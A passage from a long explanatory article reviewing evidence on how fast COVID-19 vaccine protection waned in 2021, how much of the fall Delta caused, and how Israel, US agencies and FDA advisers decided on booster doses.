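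A later Qatari study, *Duration of COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine Effectiveness against Severe Disease*, looked only at infected people. It found that vaccination cut their risk of needing intensive care by 89% in the first four months after the second dose, and it reported no waning after that. This fits the Israeli data, in which the ratios for infection and severe disease were similar. But someone whose protection against infection has waned is still more likely to need intensive care, because they are more likely to be infected.

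### How much of the fall was Delta?

Goldberg and colleagues showed that protection waned against Delta, but they did not measure how much protection Delta had removed at the outset. Even in people aged 60 or over who were vaccinated in May, the vaccine was only 75% effective in July, compared with about 95% in Israel's first studies. This fivefold rise in risk relative to unvaccinated people, from 5% to 25%, could reflect Delta, waning in the first two months or an unrepresentative unvaccinated group. Time since vaccination better explains the further rise to 43% for people vaccinated in January.

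Delta's effect is easier to separate from waning in recently vaccinated people. NEJM Journal Watch summarises an American study that found effectiveness against infection in the first month was 93% for Delta and 97% for other variants. After the fifth month, it was 53% for Delta and 67% for the others. Delta therefore reduced protection only slightly at first, and protection later fell a long way even against the other variants.

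*Effectiveness of BNT162b2 Vaccine Booster against SARS-CoV-2 Infection and Breakthrough Complications, Israel* reports that effectiveness against infection rose above 90% again within two or three weeks of a third dose, while Delta was still dominant. This suggests that Delta could not evade a strong, recent immune response. But a third dose may raise antibody levels above their earlier peak, so it could compensate for Delta's escape from immunity as well as for waning.

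Antibody measurements suggest that waning and the Delta variant together reduced protection. Cromer and colleagues estimated a 3.9-fold loss of neutralisation against Delta, which equals about seven months of waning at their half-life of 108 days. Khoury and colleagues' curve, with Pfizer's starting titre of 2.4, gives these efficacies against symptomatic disease.

| | Original virus | Delta |
|---|---|---|
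| Soon after the second dose | 93% | 75% |
| Six months later | 79% | 49% |

On this calculation, Delta alone reduces protection by 18 percentage points and six months of waning alone reduces it by 14, but together they reduce it by 44. The combined loss is greater than the sum because either change moves people off the flat top of the curve and onto a steeper part, where the other change reduces protection more. Israel's wave of breakthrough infections therefore cannot be neatly attributed to either waning or Delta alone.

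The 49% is close to the 50% to 58% that Goldberg and colleagues estimated for people vaccinated in January, but some of that agreement is luck. The curve gives too low a figure for recently vaccinated people facing Delta. It also predicts that the risk after six months is only 1.2 times the risk after four, whereas the Israeli ratios for two extra months were 1.6 or 1.7. Antibody tests in Israeli health workers make this gap harder to explain, because their average neutralising titre fell from 557 to 119 over six months, with most of the fall in the first three, according to CIDRAP.

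Either the Israeli comparisons were still partly confounded, or protection against infection depends on something that neutralisation tests on blood do not measure. The second is plausible because antibody levels had not predicted asymptomatic infections in the Oxford-AstraZeneca trial.

### July, August and October

At the end of July, a careful reader could have concluded that the vaccine was preventing fewer infections than in the spring but still preventing most severe disease. The 39% estimate deserved little weight. But Thomas and colleagues had just reported efficacy falling to 84% in a randomised trial that ended before Delta spread in the United States, so waning was the most likely explanation for at least part of the Israeli fall. Nobody outside the ministry and its collaborators could yet say how large that part was. Goldberg and colleagues write that Israel offered third doses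 to older people from 30 July on the basis of their results, which they published a month later.

By the end of August there was strong evidence that protection against infection was waning. The national data, the matched Maccabi groups and the first Qatari results all indicated this, and no single bias could easily explain all three. The evidence that protection against severe disease was waning was suggestive for people over 60 and too weak to judge for anyone younger. The best single estimate was the ratio of about 1.6 for two extra months, though confounding may have inflated it.

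The final Israeli and Qatari papers appeared in October, and the American study found similar results for infection and stable protection against hospitalisation (87% after one month and 88% after five). It was then reasonable to expect two doses to prevent about half of Delta infections, or fewer, after six months. Extending the trend further was still unsafe. If the relative risk of 43% for Israelis over 60 had kept growing 1.6-fold every two months, it would have reached 69% at month eight and passed 100% by month ten. In Qatar, however, effectiveness had stopped falling at around 20%. A forecast of more than 80% protection against severe disease over the next few months was well supported for people under 60 and somewhat less so for older people, as long as Delta remained dominant.

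## The decision to offer boosters in 2021

In the summer of 2021, health officials had to decide on boosters before researchers had settled how fast protection was waning. A third dose was worth offering only if two doses would protect people too little in the coming months, so each decision relied on a forecast of that protection. Israel, the White House and the FDA's advisers drew different conclusions from overlapping evidence.

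### From a yearly dose to a third dose

By early June, Pfizer and Moderna had estimated that people might need a dose every year, as with influenza. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lasting protection from vaccines might diminish need for yearly boosters* (2021) reported that Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist who advised the FDA, would be surprised if people needed a yearly booster. In the same article, Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease expert, expected a booster "at some time" and said the interval was still an open question.

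These forecasts are hard to score, because none came with a probability and nobody defined what needing a booster meant. Someone who wanted to prevent infections would need one much sooner than someone who only wanted to stay out of hospital.

On 8 July, Pfizer said it would soon ask the FDA to authorise a third dose. The company thought people would probably need one within 6 to 12 months of vaccination, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC, FDA contradict Pfizer on COVID-19 vaccine booster*. The American Hospital Association (2021) reported early results showing an immune response 5 to 10 times higher after a third dose than after two. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Mikael Dolsten, also cited signs of waning in Israel, which he called "a small data set". Pfizer's own trial provided better evidence, a fall in efficacy to 84%, but the company did not publish it until 28 July.

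That evening, the CDC and FDA (2021) replied that fully vaccinated Americans did not need a booster "at this time". Pfizer and the agencies could both have been right, because Pfizer was predicting the following months and the agencies were describing the present, but many people took the reply as a contradiction.

### Five months, eight months or six

Israel acted first, offering third doses to high-risk groups from 12 July and, from 30 July, to everyone aged 60 or over who had received a second dose at least five months earlier. By the end of August it was offering them to anyone over 12 after the same interval, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *Israeli data shows Pfizer booster 93% effective*.

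On 18 August, the US government announced that it would offer boosters to all adults eight months after their second dose of an mRNA vaccine. The programme would start in the week of 20 September if the FDA and the CDC's advisers agreed. In *Joint Statement from HHS Public Health and Medical Experts*, Walensky, Woodcock and colleagues (2021) explicitly forecast that protection against severe disease "could diminish in the months ahead". At a briefing that day, the White House (2021) presented these estimates of effectiveness against infection.

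| Group | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New York State residents | 92% | 80% |
| Mayo Clinic patients, Pfizer vaccine | 76% | 42% |
| Mayo Clinic patients, Moderna vaccine | 86% | 76% |
| Nursing home residents | 75% | 53% |
| Health and other frontline workers | 92% before Delta | 64% with Delta |

All the figures show that protection against infection had fallen, but the cause was unclear. Among the frontline workers, effectiveness against Delta did not depend on how long ago they had been vaccinated, which suggested immune escape more than waning. The other comparisons were between earlier and later months, so they could not separate waning from immune escape.

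Protection against hospitalisation had barely changed. One study of about 3,000 hospital patients found that it was still high 13 to 24 weeks after vaccination, although only about 7% of the virus samples sequenced were Delta. Officials therefore relied on judgement, supported by early reports from Israel, when they forecast that severe disease would rise after infections did. Vivek Murthy, the Surgeon General, explained that infections seemed to rise around six months after vaccination and that officials expected hospital admissions to rise later. They decided to offer boosters at eight months, but he said there was "nothing magical about this number".

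Fauci also used antibody data to argue for boosters. He said that antibody levels decline over time, that higher levels go with higher efficacy, that Delta may require higher levels, and that a third dose raises them at least tenfold. Each step had good support, but the argument was strongest for milder illness. When a reporter asked about T cells, Fauci said they very likely helped stop an infection from progressing but were much harder to measure in large groups. The antibody data therefore left out part of the immune response that mattered most to the forecast.

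Pfizer applied on 25 August to license a booster dose at about six months (Gruber, 2021, *Application for Licensure of a Booster Dose of COMIRNATY, COVID-19 Vaccine, mRNA*). Three intervals had now been proposed, and no study had compared them.

### Two votes in September

The FDA's outside advisers met on 17 September. Pfizer relied on a study of 306 people's responses to a third dose and on data from Israel's campaign, according to FDAnews' *FDA Appears Ready to Ask Pfizer-BioNTech for More Studies*. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the FDA's own reviewers had written that two doses still protected Americans against severe disease.

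The FDA's *Summary Minutes 167th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021) records that the advisers voted 16 to 2 against approving a booster for everyone aged 16 or over. They questioned how much it would add to the protection younger people already had. They also worried about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that had occurred after second doses, most often in males aged 16 and 17. Nobody yet knew whether a third dose would raise that risk further.

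The advisers then voted 18 to 0 for emergency use of the booster in people aged 65 or over. The minutes list age as the only criterion, but CIDRAP News' *FDA advisors OK Pfizer COVID booster for seniors, high-risk groups* reported that the vote also covered people at high risk of severe disease. According to Fierce Pharma, Ofer Levy, one of the advisers, said boosters might eventually be right for the general population but added, "I just don't think we're there yet in terms of the data."

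Even the narrower group caused disagreement. On 23 September the CDC's advisers supported boosters for older people and those with certain medical conditions but not for health workers as a group, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer COVID Booster Recommendations From CDC Panel Narrower Than FDA's EUA*. By 9 December, after the first trial results and the arrival of Omicron, the FDA had authorised a third dose for everyone aged 16 or over.

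### What the two sides disagreed about

Supporters of early boosting could make their case before protection against severe disease had fallen sharply. If that protection depended partly on antibodies, which were falling, it would probably fall too, but later because it had started higher. By the time hospital data confirmed the decline, many people would already be ill, and a national campaign would take weeks to reach the rest. Fauci warned that officials who waited for something bad to happen would find themselves "playing catch-up".

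In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to viewpoint article on COVID-19 booster vaccines for general populations* (2021), the epidemiologist Azra Ghani pointed out that a fall in protection from 95% to 90% could substantially increase hospital admissions across a population. Admissions among vaccinated people would double, because their risk would rise from 5% to 10% of an unvaccinated person's. Ghani also argued that boosters could protect vulnerable people indirectly by reducing transmission. That was plausible, but Fauci acknowledged in August that nobody knew whether a third dose would do so.

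Opponents of boosters for everyone published their case in The Lancet on 13 September. They argued that a loss of protection against infection would not necessarily be followed by a similar loss against severe disease, because memory cells outlast antibodies. The lymph-node study gave this argument some support. They also distrusted the observational data. Countries had vaccinated people at high risk first, so the earliest recipients might have fared worse even without waning. In one set of Israeli figures, protection against severe disease was lower in people vaccinated in January or April than in those vaccinated in February or March, a pattern that waning alone would not produce.

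Their other main argument was about supply. Most of the world's people were still unvaccinated, and a first course prevents far more severe illness than a third dose given to someone already well protected. Mike Ryan of the World Health Organization compared giving boosters to handing extra lifejackets to people who already had them.

The two sides agreed on most of the facts, including that protection against infection had fallen and that protection against severe disease was still high. They disagreed about whether protection against severe disease would later fall too, and whether preventing mild infections justified a booster. They also disagreed about which mistake would be worse. Boosting too late could lead to deaths at home, while boosting too early could expose young people to side effects for little benefit and use up doses that others needed more.

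Peter Marks, a senior FDA scientist, asked the agency's advisers to set aside "issues related to global vaccine equity", Medical Xpress (2021) reported. That was a reasonable limit for a drug regulator, but the advisers' 18 to 0 vote therefore doesn't show where they thought the doses would do the most good.

### Acting before the forecast is certain

A simple example with invented numbers shows why a government might offer boosters even if it thinks protection will probably hold. Among a million people aged 60 or over, the virus would cause 10,000 hospital admissions over the next four months if nobody were vaccinated. Two doses have been preventing 95% of admissions, which leaves 500. The government sees an 80% chance that this will continue and a 20% chance that protection will average only 85%, which would leave 1,500.

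A third dose would keep protection at 95%. The government counts the dose's side effects and the cost of the campaign as equivalent to 50 hospital admissions. It could instead wait two months for conclusive data, but half of any extra admissions would happen during those two months.

| Choice | Loss if protection holds | Loss if protection falls | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost now | 550 | 550 | 550 |
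| Wait, then boost if necessary | 500 | 1,050 | 610 |
| Never boost | 500 | 1,500 | 700 |

Boosting now has the lowest expected loss, even though the government thinks boosters are four times as likely to prove unnecessary as necessary. With these numbers, boosting has a lower expected loss than waiting whenever the chance that protection will fall is above about 9%. Even if protection then held, the decision would have been right given what the government knew.

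The answer changes for people with a twentieth of the risk, because a third dose would prevent only 50 admissions per million even if their protection were certain to fall. That benefit is no greater than the dose's assumed drawbacks. This supports the way the FDA's advisers divided the population by age, as do later Israeli data in EAN's *Protection against COVID-19 by BNT162b2 booster across age groups*. During the Delta wave, people aged 60 or over who had a booster had 5.4 fewer severe cases per 100,000 person-days than those who had not, or about 1,600 fewer per million people each month. For those aged 40 to 59, the difference was 0.6, or about 180 per million each month. A more cautious comparison gave monthly differences of about 570 per million in the older group and 30 per million in the younger group.

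The example also shows how strong the argument about supply is. A million doses could instead fully vaccinate 500,000 people who had received none. If these people were as old as the booster recipients and faced the same wave, vaccinating them would prevent 4,750 admissions. Boosters would prevent an average of 200, or 1,000 if protection were certain to fall. On these numbers, sending the doses abroad is far better if they reach such people in time.

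US officials rejected the idea that they had to choose between boosters at home and donations abroad. They expected to give about 100 million boosters in the coming months while donating more than 200 million doses. Boosters may still have left fewer doses for other countries, depending on whether the government would have donated the extra doses if it had not used them as boosters. Uncertainty about waning could justify early boosting for older people, but it could not show what the government would otherwise have done with those doses.

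### The first results from third doses

In *BNT162b2 vaccine booster dose protection*, Bar-On, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied 1.14 million Israelis aged 60 or over, using data up to 22 August. People counted towards the two-dose group until their third dose, and joined the booster group 12 days after it.

| | Two doses | Third dose at least 12 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Person-days of observation | 4.0 million | 3.4 million |
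| Confirmed infections | 3,473 | 313 |
| Severe cases | 330 | 32 |

After adjustment for age, sex, community, vaccination date and the growth of the epidemic, the infection rate was 11.4 times lower in the booster group (10.0 to 12.9). The rate of severe disease was 15.5 times lower (10.5 to 22.8).

Some of this difference may have come from behaviour. Boosted people had fewer recorded infections from the first day, before the dose could have worked, probably because they were avoiding exposure and taking fewer tests. Bar-On and colleagues therefore also compared infection rates among boosted people from day 12 onwards with rates on days 4 to 6, which reduced the estimated benefit to 4.7-fold. If two doses were still preventing half of infections, three would prevent about 96% by the main estimate and 89% by the lower one, a large short-term improvement in either case.

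*Protection of BNT162B2 vaccine booster against covid-19 in Israel* (Bar-On, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) used nine more days of data and found similar reductions, 11.3-fold for infection and 19.5-fold for severe illness. Another Israeli study, reviewed in the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Effectiveness of a third dose of the BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine*, estimated that a third dose prevented 93% of the hospital admissions that would have occurred with two doses.

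Pfizer's randomised trial largely ruled out differences in behaviour as an explanation for the boosters' apparent benefit, because neither the participants nor the staff assessing them initially knew who had received a booster. Moreira (2022), in *Safety and Efficacy of a Third Dose of BNT162b2 Covid-19 Vaccine*, reports that 10,136 people who had received two doses joined the trial in July and August 2021. The median gap between the second and third injections was nearly 11 months. Among people with no sign of earlier infection, 6 in the booster group and 123 in the placebo group developed COVID-19, a relative efficacy of 95.3% (89.5 to 98.3).

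That is a 21-fold reduction, with an interval from about 10-fold to 59-fold. It is compatible with the main Israeli estimate and suggests that the conservative estimate of 4.7-fold was too low, although the trial counted only symptomatic cases. The long gap between doses may also have exaggerated the booster's benefit, because protection had more time to wane in the placebo group than in most Israelis.

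Some of the trial's results also supported the case against general boosting. About 40 people had to receive a booster to prevent one illness over the follow-up period, and nobody in the placebo group went to hospital with COVID-19. Two people in that group met the FDA's definition of severe disease, both because of low blood oxygen. Two doses therefore still seemed to protect well against serious illness after 11 months, even with Delta dominant. But the participants were generally healthy and had a median age of 53, so the trial could not rule out a meaningful loss of protection among frail or very old people. The sample was also small enough that, despite no admissions among 123 cases, the true admission rate could have been as high as 3% of cases.

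### Was the two-month problem repeated?

It was unclear how long protection from a third dose would last, as it had been for the original vaccines in December 2020, and at first researchers had even less follow-up data to estimate this from.

| Evidence | Data up to | Time since the third dose |
|---|---|---|
| First Israeli analysis | 22 August | about 24 days at most |
| Final version of that analysis | 31 August | about a month at most |
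| Israeli study of hospital admissions | 23 September | about eight weeks at most |
| Randomised trial | 5 October | median of 2.5 months |

When the FDA's advisers voted, the longest published follow-up of illness after Israel's boosters was about half the two-month median that the agency had required in 2020. Officials and Pfizer still predicted lasting benefits, though neither had long-term data on illness after a third dose. Walensky and colleagues had written in August that a booster would "prolong" the durability of protection, and Pfizer told the FDA that a booster could do so, according to Good Morning America's *New Pfizer data makes case for booster shots*.

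The trial could compare the booster with placebo only for a short time, because from 24 September its investigators offered the vaccine to the placebo group, for much the same ethical reasons as in the first trial. Between two and four months after the injection, there was one case in the booster group and 14 in the placebo group, giving an efficacy of 93.3%. The interval runs from 56.1% to 99.8%, so protection could have been steady or already falling quickly.

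This time, though, forecasters had already seen protection against infection fall within months of the second dose, and they had no strong reason to assume that the third would be different. The short follow-up was also much less of a problem for the immediate decision than for predictions that a third dose would complete the course or that one dose a year would be enough. In the example above, a booster has to work for only four months to be worth giving to older people.

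Israel's later data confirmed that the booster's benefit was not permanent. *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 Vaccine Booster against SARS-CoV-2 Infection and Breakthrough Complications, Israel* reports that effectiveness against infection stayed near its peak for 8 weeks in people aged 16 to 59 and 11 weeks in those aged 60 or over, then declined slowly. The decline became steeper towards the end of the 20-week study, but those weeks fell in December or later, when Omicron was spreading, so waning may not explain all of the change. The slow decline had begun before then, soon after the period that the randomised trial could measure well.

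## How well protection against severe disease was predicted

US officials and opponents of boosters for everyone had disagreed about whether protection against severe disease would decline as protection against infection had. Khoury and colleagues' antibody curve implied that it would, but later and by less. By early 2022, researchers had enough data on the first six months after vaccination to check these forecasts. How accurate the forecasts appeared depended partly on how researchers measured the loss of protection.

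### Eighteen studies of the first six months

Feikin, Higdon and colleagues (2022), in *Duration of effectiveness of vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 infection and COVID-19 disease*, pooled studies that appeared before Omicron spread widely. They screened 13,744 studies and kept 18, three of them randomised trials. The 18 studies gave 78 sets of estimates for the Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. Each study had to report protection separately for successive periods after the last dose, because an average over the whole follow-up can hide waning, as Pfizer's average of 91.3% did.

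The team fitted a line to each set of estimates:

log(1 − effectiveness) = a + b × log(months since the last dose)

The numbers a and b could differ between sets, and more precise estimates had more weight in the fit. The fitted lines gave the following average percentage-point falls in effectiveness between month one and month six.

| Outcome | All ages (95% interval) | Older people (95% interval) |
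|---|---|---|
| Infection | 21.0 (13.9 to 29.8) | 20.7 (10.2 to 36.6) |
| Symptomatic disease | 24.9 (13.4 to 41.6) | 32.0 (11.0 to 69.0) |
| Severe disease | 10.0 (6.1 to 15.4) | 9.5 (5.7 to 14.6) |

The forecast was right about severe disease, since protection against it fell less than half as much as protection against infection or symptomatic disease. In 29 of the 36 sets of estimates for severe disease, effectiveness never dropped below 70%.

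Delta's arrival cannot explain most of the decline. In studies limited to a single variant or very similar ones, effectiveness still fell by 18.0 percentage points against infection and 7.8 against severe disease. Feikin and colleagues also cite randomised evidence from July and August 2021, when Delta was dominant. In the Pfizer and Moderna trials, people vaccinated at the start fell ill at up to 1.76 and 1.57 times the rate, respectively, of those who received placebo first and the vaccine months later.

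The averages for severe disease are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest. The team judged seven of the 18 studies to be at serious risk of bias, mostly because they did not fully adjust for differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

### Five million vaccinated adults in England

In *Waning effectiveness of BNT162b2 and ChAdOx1 covid-19 vaccines over six months*, Horne, Hulme and colleagues (2022) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They used OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing the linked health records of about 24 million people in England. They compared 1.95 million adults who had received two Pfizer doses and 3.22 million who had received two AstraZeneca doses with 2.42 million unvaccinated adults.

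The team divided the time from two weeks after the second dose into six periods of four weeks. For each period they estimated a hazard ratio, the rate of an event among vaccinated people divided by the rate among similar unvaccinated people on the same dates. They measured waning as the factor by which this ratio grew from one period to the next. With growth of 1.2, for example, a hazard ratio of 0.50 becomes 0.60 and then 0.72. The growth per period for people aged 65 or over was as follows.

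| Outcome | Pfizer (95% interval) | AstraZeneca (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 1.29 (1.23 to 1.35) | 1.19 (1.14 to 1.24) |
| Hospital admission with COVID-19 | 1.26 (1.17 to 1.36) | 1.23 (1.07 to 1.40) |
| Death with COVID-19 | 1.34 (1.09 to 1.64) | 1.31 (1.07 to 1.61) |

Protection against hospital admission and death waned about as fast as protection against a positive test. But protection against admission started so high that it was still about 80% for Pfizer and 75% for AstraZeneca after six months.

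The figures for positive tests are clearly flawed. By the last period, some vaccinated groups were testing positive at up to 1.86 times the rate of unvaccinated people, which waning alone cannot cause. Vaccinated people were two to four times as likely to take a test. This difference in testing grew only slightly during the study, so it distorts the hazard ratios much more than it distorts their growth.

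Differences in health between the groups may also have biased the estimates for admissions and deaths. In the first period, Pfizer recipients died of causes other than COVID-19 at 0.29 to 0.47 times the rate of unvaccinated people. The vaccine is very unlikely to have prevented those deaths, so the unvaccinated group was probably in poorer health in ways the records did not capture. By the last period, the ratio had risen to between 0.55 and 0.58. If the same difference affected COVID-19 admissions, part of the apparent waning came from the two groups becoming more alike. This is unlikely to explain all of the waning, because the ratios for COVID-19 outcomes rose faster.

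### A loss of ten points can triple the risk

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from the choice of scale. A fall in effectiveness from 95% to 85% is a loss of 10 percentage points, but it triples a vaccinated person's risk relative to an unvaccinated person's, from 5% to 15%. A fall from 80% to 60% is twice as large in points but only doubles the relative risk, from 20% to 40%.

Horne and colleagues found that, among Pfizer recipients aged 65 or over, effectiveness fell by 12.8 percentage points against hospital admission and by 68.2 points against a positive test, although the two hazard ratios grew at nearly the same rate. Feikin and colleagues had also fitted their lines to the logarithm of relative risk, but reported the results in percentage points.

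Protection against severe disease can even wane faster on the relative scale. The next table uses estimates for Delta from an English study that Feikin and colleagues included.

| Vaccine and outcome | Days 14 to 69 | Day 140 onwards | Fall in points | Growth in relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, symptomatic disease | 89.8% | 69.7% | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| Pfizer, severe disease | 98.4% | 92.7% | 6 | 4.6-fold |
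| AstraZeneca, symptomatic disease | 66.7% | 47.3% | 19 | 1.6-fold |
| AstraZeneca, severe disease | 95.2% | 77.0% | 18 | 4.8-fold |

This pattern does not contradict the antibody forecast. For AstraZeneca's vaccine, Khoury and colleagues' curve implies that relative risk rises over 250 days from 27% to 65% for symptomatic disease (2.4-fold) and from 5% to 22% for severe disease (4.4-fold). The forecast that protection against severe disease would last longer was about how much protection would remain, not how fast relative risk would grow.

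Other studies disagree about relative growth, and the difference seems to depend on the vaccine. In Israel the ratios for infection and severe disease were similar. Feikin and colleagues also compare New York residents aged 65 or over who were vaccinated in January or February 2021 with those vaccinated in April. *Durability of Protection Post–Primary COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States* (Zheutlin, Ott and colleagues, 2022) uses insurance records to compare people's risk in the fifth month of follow-up or later with their risk in the first.

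| Group | Growth in risk of infection | Growth in risk of hospital admission |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Pfizer | 1.62 (1.51 to 1.73) | 1.38 (1.18 to 1.62) |
| New York, Moderna | 1.67 (1.52 to 1.84) | 1.15 (0.90 to 1.47) |
| US insurance records, Pfizer | 2.20 (2.01 to 2.40) | 2.38 (1.79 to 3.17) |
| US insurance records, Moderna | 2.07 (1.87 to 2.29) | 1.32 (0.98 to 1.79) |

For Moderna, protection against hospital admission declined less on either scale. The curve does not predict this, since it implies that the risk of severe disease rises faster in relative terms for every vaccine. But the New York ratios are unadjusted, and most of the insurance study's team worked for Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson company that developed a competing vaccine. The team's separate estimates of effectiveness also fit poorly with its ratios. A 2.20-fold rise in risk would reduce Pfizer's effectiveness against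 infection from 89% to about 76%, but the team estimated 84%.

### Which scale suits which decision

Anyone deciding whether boosters are worthwhile needs to multiply the percentage points of effectiveness lost by the risk to unvaccinated people. Suppose that over one winter, 1,000 in every million unvaccinated people would become severely ill and 100,000 would catch the virus. Among a million vaccinated people, a fall in effectiveness against severe illness from 95% to 85% would add 100 severe cases, and a fall in effectiveness against infection from 80% to 60% would add 20,000 infections.

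A hospital manager who already knows how many vaccinated patients are on the wards can use the relative scale. If the virus keeps circulating at the same rate, a fall in protection from 95% to 85% triples that number, for example from 50 to 150, even though the vaccine still prevents most severe illness.

The relative scale is also better for detecting waning, because a constant bias cancels out when one ratio is divided by another. In percentage points, the same bias distorts effectiveness more where protection is weaker. If unvaccinated people were exposed to the virus only 80% as often as vaccinated people, a true effectiveness of 95% would appear as 94%, but a true 60% would appear as 50%. Bias could therefore account for some of the extra percentage points lost against infection.

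Extending a trend is not safe on either scale. At the English growth rate of 1.26 every four weeks, older Pfizer recipients' protection against admission would fall from 80% to 50% in another 16 weeks. But *Effectiveness of BBIBP-CorV vaccine against severe outcomes of COVID-19 in Abu Dhabi* (Al Kaabi, Oulhaj and colleagues, 2022) reports that with a different vaccine, made by Sinopharm from inactivated virus, protection against admission fell from 82.8% two months after full vaccination to 62.1% after six, and then did not fall further up to month 12.

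### Testing the antibody forecast

Cromer and colleagues tested the 2021 curve for severe disease as they had for symptomatic disease, by calculating the titre expected in each group. They had 206 estimates of effectiveness against severe COVID-19.

For Pfizer recipients facing Delta, the calculated titres were 0.55 for weeks 5 to 9, 0.46 for weeks 10 to 14 and 0.38 for weeks 15 to 20. They combine the starting titre of 2.4, the 3.9-fold drop in titre against Delta and the 108-day half-life, with a correction for the length of the original trials.

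They then compared the protection the curve predicts for each titre with the protection observed. Of the 206 estimates, 165 (80%) fell within the curve's 95% intervals. For 29 of the other 41, predicted and observed protection were both above 90%, so most of the errors were small in practical terms. Predicted titre and observed effectiveness had a rank correlation of 0.72, and the link remained when the team analysed vaccines, variants and types of study separately.

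This was a fair test of a forecast, because the team applied their 2021 curve unchanged to later data. But some of the agreement was easy to achieve, because the curve's intervals are wide at low titres, where the original trials had no data, and many of the observed values were very imprecise. For example, observed protection against severe Delta disease among Pfizer recipients in Qatar 10 to 14 weeks after vaccination was 81.6%, but the interval ran from 0% to 99.6%, so almost any prediction would have been compatible with it.

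The team's second test predicted protection against severe disease from protection against symptomatic disease, without needing measured antibody levels. Each level of protection against symptomatic disease corresponds to one titre on the curve, and that titre implies a level of protection against severe disease. In 78 of 99 matched pairs of estimates, protection against severe disease fell within the predicted interval. The table shows the same calculation for the English data on Delta, using the parameters behind the earlier forecasts for Moderna and AstraZeneca.

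| Group | Observed, symptomatic disease | Predicted, severe disease | Observed, severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, days 14 to 69 | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| Pfizer, day 140 onwards | 70% | 94% | 93% |
| AstraZeneca, days 14 to 69 | 67% | 94% | 95% |
| AstraZeneca, day 140 onwards | 47% | 85% | 77% |

Three of the four predictions are within two percentage points of the observed values. The fourth, for the group with the lowest protection, is 8 points too high and lies outside the observed interval of 70% to 82%. The curve was therefore least accurate where a forecast mattered most. The people vaccinated earliest in England included many at high risk, which may explain some of the difference.

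Cromer and colleagues' results suggest that protection against mild COVID-19 and protection against severe COVID-19 remained linked, though the relationship was not linear. Some researchers had described the two as "decoupled" because protection against mild disease fell sharply while protection against severe disease stayed high. The evidence covers only mRNA vaccines and AstraZeneca's. Cromer and colleagues note that inactivated vaccines may protect better against severe Omicron disease than antibody levels alone would suggest.

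### Antibodies or memory cells?

The fit of an antibody curve does not prove that antibodies provide all of the protection. It helps to separate two effects, as Hansen (2024), in *Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes*, does with this formula:

relative risk of admission = relative risk of infection × relative risk of admission once infected

Suppose that protection against infection falls from 80% to 40%, while vaccinated people who are infected still have a quarter of the admission risk of infected unvaccinated people. The relative risk of infection rises from 20% to 60%, and that of admission from 5% to 15%. Both triple, roughly as they did in England, but the vaccine still prevents 85% of admissions. The similar growth rates of the two relative risks in Horne and colleagues' study therefore suggest that protection against progression from infection to severe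 illness hardly waned.

Protection against severe disease is hard to measure by studying only infected people. *Some principles for using epidemiologic study results to parameterize transmission models* points out that this protection can appear to rise over time if protection against infection wanes faster than protection against hospital admission. This can happen without anyone's immunity improving, because the vaccinated people who become infected later may include many whose antibodies would once have blocked the infection and who still resist severe illness well.

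One explanation for the lasting protection is that preventing severe disease takes less antibody. On the 2021 curves, the antibody level that gives 50% protection is about 6.5 times lower for severe disease than for symptomatic disease. Elias and colleagues note that the gap between the two curves gives the predicted protection against progression from symptomatic to severe disease. For AstraZeneca's vaccine, the earlier figures imply that protection against progression falls from about 81% to 66% over 250 days, much more slowly than protection against symptomatic disease.

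Independent evidence that protection against severe disease requires a lower antibody titre is mixed. In *An immune correlate of SARS-CoV-2 infection and severity of reinfections*, 80% protection required a titre of 2,551 against any infection but 656 against moderate or severe illness. For 50% protection, the titres were almost the same, at 327 and 284. Treatment trials provide stronger evidence that antibodies can stop an infection from progressing. Cromer and colleagues report that injected antibodies cut the risk of hospital admission by up to 85% when patients received them within five days of first symptoms.

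The other explanation is immune memory. According to *Role of antiviral CD8+ T cell immunity to SARS-CoV-2 infection and vaccination*, memory CD8 T cells multiply quickly in a breakthrough infection and may make it less severe. T cells are also less affected by new variants. *Reduced spike specific T-cell responses in COVID-19 vaccinated subjects* cites a finding that more than 80% of the viral fragments T cells recognise are unchanged across the main variants.

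Protection is harder to prove directly for T cells than for antibodies, because researchers cannot simply transfer T cells from one person to another and test the effect. *SARS-CoV-2*, a 2023 review of immunity and vaccines, argues indirectly from antibody treatment. Very high doses of antibody reduced the amount of virus in patients only about fourfold, while patients who mounted their own immune response had a far larger reduction. This suggests that antibodies are not the only important defence, but a patient's own response includes both antibodies and T cells, so the comparison does not show how much the T cells contributed.

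People with higher antibody levels also tend to have higher T cell levels, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Longer follow-up is more informative, because antibody alone should eventually stop protecting people, while memory cells might continue to. If antibody levels keep halving every 108 days, the curve predicts that AstraZeneca's protection against severe disease from the original virus will be about 62% after a year. *Risk factors affecting COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness identified from 290 cross-country observational studies* found that protection from vaccines of this type stayed between 82% and 87%, while protection from mRNA vaccines fell from 98% to 86%.

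Antibody levels may have declined more slowly after the first months, which would explain part of the difference. Memory cells are a plausible explanation for the rest. Over the first six months, though, the lower antibody requirement for protection against severe disease predicts most of the observed pattern, and a forecaster in 2021 could have used it without measuring T cells.

### Patients in hospital for another reason

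Hospital data can also make protection against severe disease look weaker than it is. Hospitals that test every patient will find some who have the virus but came in with, say, a broken leg. A vaccine protects against these incidental cases only as well as it protects against infection.

Hansen illustrates the size of this bias with a vaccine that prevents 80% of infections and 95% of true COVID-19 admissions. If 2% of the population is in hospital for other reasons, the vaccine appears to prevent only 87.4% of admissions. If protection against infection then falls to 20% and protection against progression stays the same, true protection against admission falls to 80%, but measured protection falls to 49.7%. The measured drop is 38 percentage points and the true drop is 15, although the true and measured relative risks both quadruple. The 2% is high for a general population, and the error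 is much smaller with 0.1%.

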